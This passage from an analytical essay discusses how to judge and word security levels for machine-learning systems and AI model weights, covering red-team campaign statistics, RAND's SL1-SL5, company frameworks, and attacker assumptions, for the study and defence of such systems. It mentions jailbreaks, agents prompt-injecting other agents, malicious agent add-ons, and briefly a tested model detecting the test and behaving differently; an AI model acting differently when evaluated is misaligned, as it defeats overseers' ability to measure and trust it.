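Suppose "unsafe" means that a given attacker can reach the threshold, and the testers check every success, so q₀ is close to zero. If q₁ is 90%, one failed campaign lowers the probability that the attacker can succeed from 50% to 9%. If q₁ is 20%, the probability falls only to 44%, even though the testers may have worked just as hard.

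An entire campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last response. A second campaign counts as another trial only if it starts afresh, with different people or a different random seed and no shared notes. Even then, two teams that learned from the same papers may miss the same attack, so their results are probably not fully independent.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a comparable system that they know an attacker of this profile can break. They could use a version with a planted weakness, as Zimmermann and colleagues did, or an older release with a known jailbreak that they don't disclose to the team. Kaur notes that AI companies routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on these models. The control can mislead if the real target detects that it is under test and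 behaves differently.

A clean result on a fixed set of prompts can be good evidence against a common failure but nearly useless against a rare one. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 independent prompts shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the same result shifts them by a factor of only 1.3.

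A reader who wants to weigh a failed search needs to know:

- which profile the testers used, including their experience or the model that attacked for them, and whether they knew how the defence worked
- how many separate campaigns they ran, how much time, money and computing power each one used, and what made them stop
- whether they adapted their attacks to the responses, and where any random attempts came from
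- how often the same procedure broke a system with a known weakness
- the best success rate they reached, since 45% under a threshold of 50% is very different from 2%
- the version of the system and the date

Few developers publish exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. In nine public disclosures by developers of advanced models, Kaur found only one result that included both counts.

### Wording the claim

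A report should separate attacker profiles with a working attack, those with a proof that no attack is possible, and those for which testers found nothing, because each permits different inferences. A working attack shows that every stronger attacker could also succeed, and a proof of impossibility shows that every weaker attacker would fail. A residual vulnerability in a certified product counts as a working attack, since the evaluators know that somebody could exploit it. If testers found nothing, we can't infer whether attackers with other profiles could succeed, or even whether one with the tested profile could.

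For the cheque service with its smoothed classifier, and with invented results, the claim could read:

> These results are for version 3.2 of the service, which we tested in November 2026. The attacker wants the service to accept an altered cheque, and we count an attack as feasible if it gets at least 50% of 200 altered cheques accepted. We showed a feasible attack for someone who has scores, similar data and 10,000 queries per cheque. It got 114 cheques (57%) accepted, and we checked each one by hand. A weaker attacker may also be able to succeed. A proof rules out a feasible attack for anyone who can change a cheque image by no more than 0.5, whatever they know or spend, but it does not cover larger changes. Within that limit the classifier keeps rejecting 124 of the 200 cheques, so no attack can get more than 76 (38%) accepted. For each of the 124, the proof has at most a 0.1% chance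 of being wrong. We found no feasible attack for someone who has only labels and 10,000 queries per cheque, but we have not shown that this attacker will fail. Our best attempt got 62 cheques (31%) accepted. Two teams worked separately for 40 hours each, knew how the defence works and adapted their attacks to its responses. Campaigns of the same kind broke 8 of 10 comparable systems with a planted weakness.

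## Using a level to judge a deployed system

A bank that reads a claim like the one for version 3.2 of the cheque service still has to decide whether the service is good enough to use. It needs to know which attackers the service must withstand, which ones the vendor designed it for, and which ones it has withstood in tests. People often use one number for all three.

### Needed, designed and demonstrated

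IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing factories, power plants and other industrial sites, distinguishes between target, capability and achieved levels. In the process that Microchip's *The ISA/IEC 62443 Approach to Security* describes, the site's owner assesses the risks, sets a target level, then buys and installs components that each have their own capability level. The owner then checks whether the installed system's achieved level is at least as high as the target. If it isn't, the owner has to upgrade the system or add other protections, as LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026) explain.

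Each level, from 1 to 4, describes an attacker. In ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, a guide from an industry alliance, level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. Level 2 protects against someone with simple means, few resources, general skills and little motivation. Levels 3 and 4 protect against attackers who have sophisticated means and know industrial control systems, with level 4 attackers having more resources and stronger motivation. A resilience level would leave out motivation, because motivation mostly affects whether someone attacks, not whether the attack works.

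The capability level is the easiest to misread. Dragos' *Understanding ISA/IEC 62443* defines it by the protections built into a component, but someone still has to integrate and configure that component. The manufacturer declares this level, as Seqred's *IEC 62443* notes. A factory that buys level 3 controllers but leaves the default password on one of them has achieved much less than level 3.

Even an achieved level may not involve an attack, because an owner can confirm that every required protection is in place without anyone trying to break in. A demonstrated level requires someone to attempt an attack.

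Owners set targets for each zone, which the IEC, the publisher of the standards, describes as a set of assets grouped by risk. Separate targets would also suit a learned system, since its weights may need more protection than its public interface. According to Seqred, a thorough revision of a 2010 text in the series reorganises the requirements for security programmes and adds a way to track progress, but Seqred's guide still uses target, capability and achieved levels.

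### RAND's five levels

The best-known levels for AI are about the theft of model weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, proposed them in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing about 30 experts. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, repeat the definitions, which come to roughly this:

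| Attackers | Comparable to | Budget | A system at the matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some expertise, for several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, for several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months, or an insider with fewer resources but much more access | $1 million | SL3: likely thwarts them |
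| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 specialists for a year, with state support | $10 million | SL4: likely thwarts most |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists for years, with expertise years ahead of the public's | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most |

A RAND level, like the label on a safe, describes attackers the system should withstand. If a system meets SL2 but not SL3, some attacker in OC3 could probably succeed against it.

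RAND gets a single scale by defining each class to include the capacities of the classes below it, but a class can still contain attackers who can't be ranked against each other. A disgruntled researcher has more access than a crime syndicate but far less money, so neither is stronger in the partial order. RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes about the same investment, and its SL3 measures cover both. This grouping is convenient for planning defences, but a company that learns only that an OC3 attacker succeeded in a test can't tell whether to watch its staff more closely or fix its servers.

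Each level also comes with a list of protective measures, which RAND describes as estimated minimum requirements and not a complete standard. To draw up the lists, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker. If a method scores above 1 for a class, the matching level generally includes measures against it.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The higher levels are therefore a less certain guide to which attackers their measures would stop.

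Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later added five levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They call the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 and the new ones ISL1 to ISL5. They note that a company might reasonably aim for WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The draft is meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but it leaves open whether private companies can vet their staff well enough, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against the most capable states.

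### Who decides what is needed

RAND doesn't say which level a particular model needs. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases the level on what the model can do, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon. Version 3.1, from April 2026, raised the standard to "Security Level 2+" for models that people could misuse. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, this means RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

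Google can also decide that its model's security is adequate because it matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities. This is partly reasonable, since a thief who can steal an equivalent model elsewhere gains little from stealing Google's. But if every company reasoned this way, each could justify weak security by pointing to the others.

A company may also promise less security than it thinks is needed. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy presented security against state attackers as a commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic now recommends RAND's SL4 for the whole industry but commits itself only to keeping its existing ASL-3 protections. Someone who reads only the recommendation could mistake it for a description of how Anthropic protects its models.

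"ASL-3" and "SL3" also cover different attackers, though the names are easy to confuse. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the scope of ASL-3 security. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, such as a senior member of the research team.

The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI should make such differences easier to spot. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies have to state which attackers their security is meant to stop.

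### How a design becomes a claim

Suppose a company protects its weights by following RAND's list for SL3. It then hires two testers, who spend three weeks trying to steal the weights and fail. The company advertises "SL3 security, independently tested" in its brochure. A hospital that reads this will probably conclude that a crime syndicate couldn't steal the weights.

The testers put in six person-weeks. Ten professionals working for four months would put in about 170, nearly 30 times as much. In team size and time spent, the testers were closer to an OC2 attacker, so their failure is at most some evidence for SL2. They also never tried an attack with an insider's access.

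Now suppose someone finds an old copy of the weights on a research server, and the server's password has been in a public code repository all along. An amateur could have downloaded the weights in an afternoon. The company needed and designed for SL3, but its system did not even meet SL1. RAND warns that a less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive system, and the experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exploiting exposed credentials as feasible even for the weakest attackers.

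Testers can make up for some of their lack of time with better access. RAND's measures for SL3 include an elite outside team that sees the system's design and code and also tests insider attacks. Better access isn't enough at SL4 and SL5, because matching an OC4 operation would take 100 person-years and an OC5 operation thousands. A claim of SL4 or SL5 will therefore depend mostly on the design and on experts' opinions of it.

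Engineers can still test parts of such a design directly. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the link carries one megabit per second, copying them over it takes about six months, however skilled the attacker is. Engineers can measure the link's speed without simulating an attack by a spy agency, but they also have to check that the weights have no other way out.

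Outside assessments of AI companies' security disagree. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) states that no company meets SL3. A later newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. Security may have improved in between, or one assessment may have been based on protective measures and the other on what an attacker could do.

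The same article reports a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Using a model is different from stealing its weights, so the incident doesn't prove that the SL3 rating was wrong. RAND's levels cover only theft of the weights and explicitly exclude misuse of a model through its ordinary interface, so a company could protect its weights at SL5 and still sell access to a model that anyone can jailbreak.

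*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information verify developers' security claims. An auditor could at least establish whether "SL3" refers to a plan, installed protections or the result of an attempted theft.

### Why a level goes out of date

A system can become easier to break even if nothing about it changes. The SamSam ransomware, which RAND uses as an example, attacked computers between 2015 and 2018 through flaws that became public between 2010 and 2012. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, more than two years after a fix became available. Once a flaw is public, somebody usually adds it to an attack toolkit, and people with very little expertise can then use it. Cheap equipment also makes attacks easier. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker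 full remote control of a device.

AI can also supply expertise that an attacker lacks. In a later essay for IFP, the people who created the RAND levels say they expect AI models to increasingly empower attackers with few resources.

RAND's definitions don't make clear how to count help from an AI model. Suppose one person with $1,000 and a capable model can do what used to take ten professionals. On one reading, an OC1 attacker can now beat an SL2 system, which lowers the system's level. On another, this person now belongs in OC3, so the level stays the same but far more people can beat the system. The wording slightly favours the second reading, because it compares operations by how capable they are. Whoever assigns a resilience level can avoid the problem by stating which AI model the attacker used and what it cost.

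Other tools can also make an attack matter less. In the Log4Shell example from Anthropic's draft severity scale, the jailbreak's severity drops to zero once ordinary scanners can find the same flaw, because "the baseline moved".

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity on the same scale. A technique scores zero for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work, or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall as other tools catch up and rise when somebody posts it online, even if the model hasn't changed. A resilience level does not depend on what other tools can do, but it falls when someone publishes an easier attack.

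The organisation around a system changes too. PLCnext, a guide for users of industrial controllers, gives the example of a company that changes its rules for user accounts and forgets to delete the old accounts. Its controllers have not changed, but a former employee may now be able to log in.

Putting a date on a level helps, but readers still have to guess how long it will stay accurate. Testers could also name the events that should trigger a new test, such as a published attack on a similar system or the release of a much stronger open model.

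### Levels that depend on a secret

The weights of the cheque service's classifier are a secret of this kind. Suppose the vendor allows at most 1,000 queries per cheque. With that limit, attackers without the weights succeeded on no more than 28% of cheques in the original tests, well below the 50% threshold. If the weights leak, anyone who also has similar photographs can succeed on 88%.

The price of an attack can hide this change. At the prices assumed earlier, and with no cap on queries, the cheapest successful attack costs $600. After the leak it costs $501: $500 for the photographs and $1 for 100 queries. Someone who looked only at these prices would miss that the leak has made the vendor's cap useless.

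Secrets also differ in how easily a company can replace them. It can change a password in minutes, but to replace leaked weights it has to train a new model, and it can't take back the copies. RAND reports that at least one of the most capable models of its time has leaked irreversibly.

The more people have access to a model's weights, the more likely the weights are to leak. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some wanted to reduce the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. If each person independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18% with 20 people and 87% with 200. RAND suggests that software letting staff use the weights without copying them would ease the trade-off between access and security.

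Secrets deserve some credit as a defence, since a real attacker may never obtain them. Testers can report one result for attackers who have the secret and another for those who don't. For the cheque service with its cap, the figures would be 88% and 28%. A bank could then decide how far it trusts the vendor to protect the weights.

### How likely and how harmful

Two systems with the same level can face very different risks. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) recommends estimating how likely an attack is from what the attacker would spend and gain. The defender then considers the damage and compares the risk with the cost of a countermeasure.

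An attacker on the cheque service with scores, similar photographs and 10,000 queries succeeds on 57% of cheques and spends $100 on queries for each cheque it tries. If the service accepts cheques for up to $5,000, the attacker can expect to gain about $2,850 per attempt. If the bank sends every cheque above $150 to a human clerk who spots the forgeries, the expected gain drops to about $85, less than the queries cost. The service's resilience level hasn't changed, because the same attacker can still fool it. But a criminal who wants money has little reason to try, although someone who wants to embarrass the bank might accept the loss.

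RAND scores feasibility for a single operation and notes that the chance of a break increases with the number of operations. If a system stops 95% of OC4 operations and five independent ones target it in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but a company can't tell from a security level how many will target its own system.

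### Ways around the model

A test of the model alone can make a deployed system look weaker than it is. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers of defence. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content itself. Spammers have to get past all four. When Facebook blocks them, they usually can't tell which layer did it, and the same post may get different responses at different times. An attack that needs 10,000 quick queries could work well against the content classifier in a laboratory but fail at Facebook's first layer.

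A test of the model alone can also make the system look stronger than it is. Most image classifiers receive pictures that other software has already resized. In research that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, Xiao and colleagues created images that became different pictures when resized. The classifier correctly labelled what it received, but the system still gave the wrong answer the attacker wanted.

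An attack that has to get past several layers in turn takes at least as much effort as the hardest layer, but if there are several separate routes to the goal, the attacker needs only the easiest. For example, RAND points out that protecting model weights better against hackers doesn't make up for poor protection against bribery or burglary. Testers who examined only one route should say so, because their result may overstate how strong an attacker has to be.

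### Which attacker should testers assume?

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that researchers concentrate on sophisticated attacks while real attackers succeed with simple ones. They studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two members of the team reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like attempts to fool the detector.

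The attackers used simple methods. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20. Some left out the name or the logo. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign of the gradient-based methods common in research papers, although they say they can't rule them out.

The sample is good evidence that simple tricks are common but weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare, because it contained only pages the detector classified with low confidence. If an attack had made the detector classify a page as harmless with high confidence, the researchers would never have seen that page.

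They also analysed a competition in which teams altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector:

| Place | Queries | Time until the last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 days, two people |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 days, one person |
| 4th | 9,982 | Not given, but probably automated and with little human effort |

The winners' attack used the fewest queries, and the second-placed team used 343. The person in third place took much less time than the winners' 42 days, although that figure overstates the winners' work because they deliberately waited to see what others achieved. Real attackers will economise on whatever they are short of, so a criminal with unlimited queries but only an afternoon free has no reason to copy the winners.

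The first reason to assume a stronger attacker is Kerckhoffs' principle, since a defence that relies on attackers not knowing how it works fails once one of them finds out. RAND adds that known attacks are a biased sample. Most groups behind advanced, long-running intrusions remain undiscovered for years, and many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the state operations they knew of had never become public.

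Attackers also adapt. Phishers blur logos because that still works, and if detectors learned to handle blurred logos, some phishers would move on to harder methods. The methods attackers use today therefore partly reflect how weak today's defences are.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to companies spending money on an unlikely attack while common ones still get through. They quote the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who asked why the company should prioritise such attacks when so many more common ones already evade detection.

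Evidence from 2026 is mostly consistent with attackers taking the easy route. FDD (2026), an American research institute, cites an analysis by the security firm Koi.ai of ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons to AI agents. In February, Koi.ai found that 824 of about 10,700 add-ons, nearly 8%, were malicious. The malicious add-ons gave their creators access to everything the agent could reach, so the attackers only had to persuade users to install them. The people who reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access also bypassed the model's defences.

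But FDD also mentions deployed agents that have carried out prompt injections against other agents, so at least one kind of attack that researchers study has occurred outside the laboratory. None of this shows how often attackers use sophisticated methods, particularly undetected ones.

Reporting the weakest successful attacker addresses part of each side's concern. For the phishing detector, the testers would start with an attacker who has an image editor and no access to the detector. If that attacker can get enough pages through by blurring the logo, the testers list that attacker first in their report, and the company knows what to fix first. If the testers had tried only gradient-based attacks, they might have reported that an attacker needs the model's weights. Once the company has fixed the problem, the testers search again, and may eventually reach the sophisticated attackers that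 worst-case testing starts with.

The report doesn't show how many phishers will bother to blur a logo, so the company also needs incident records to set its priorities. Those who favour worst-case testing can object that a search that starts with weak attackers may use up its budget before it reaches the strong ones. A company that expects to be attacked by a state should therefore have its testers start with state-level attackers.
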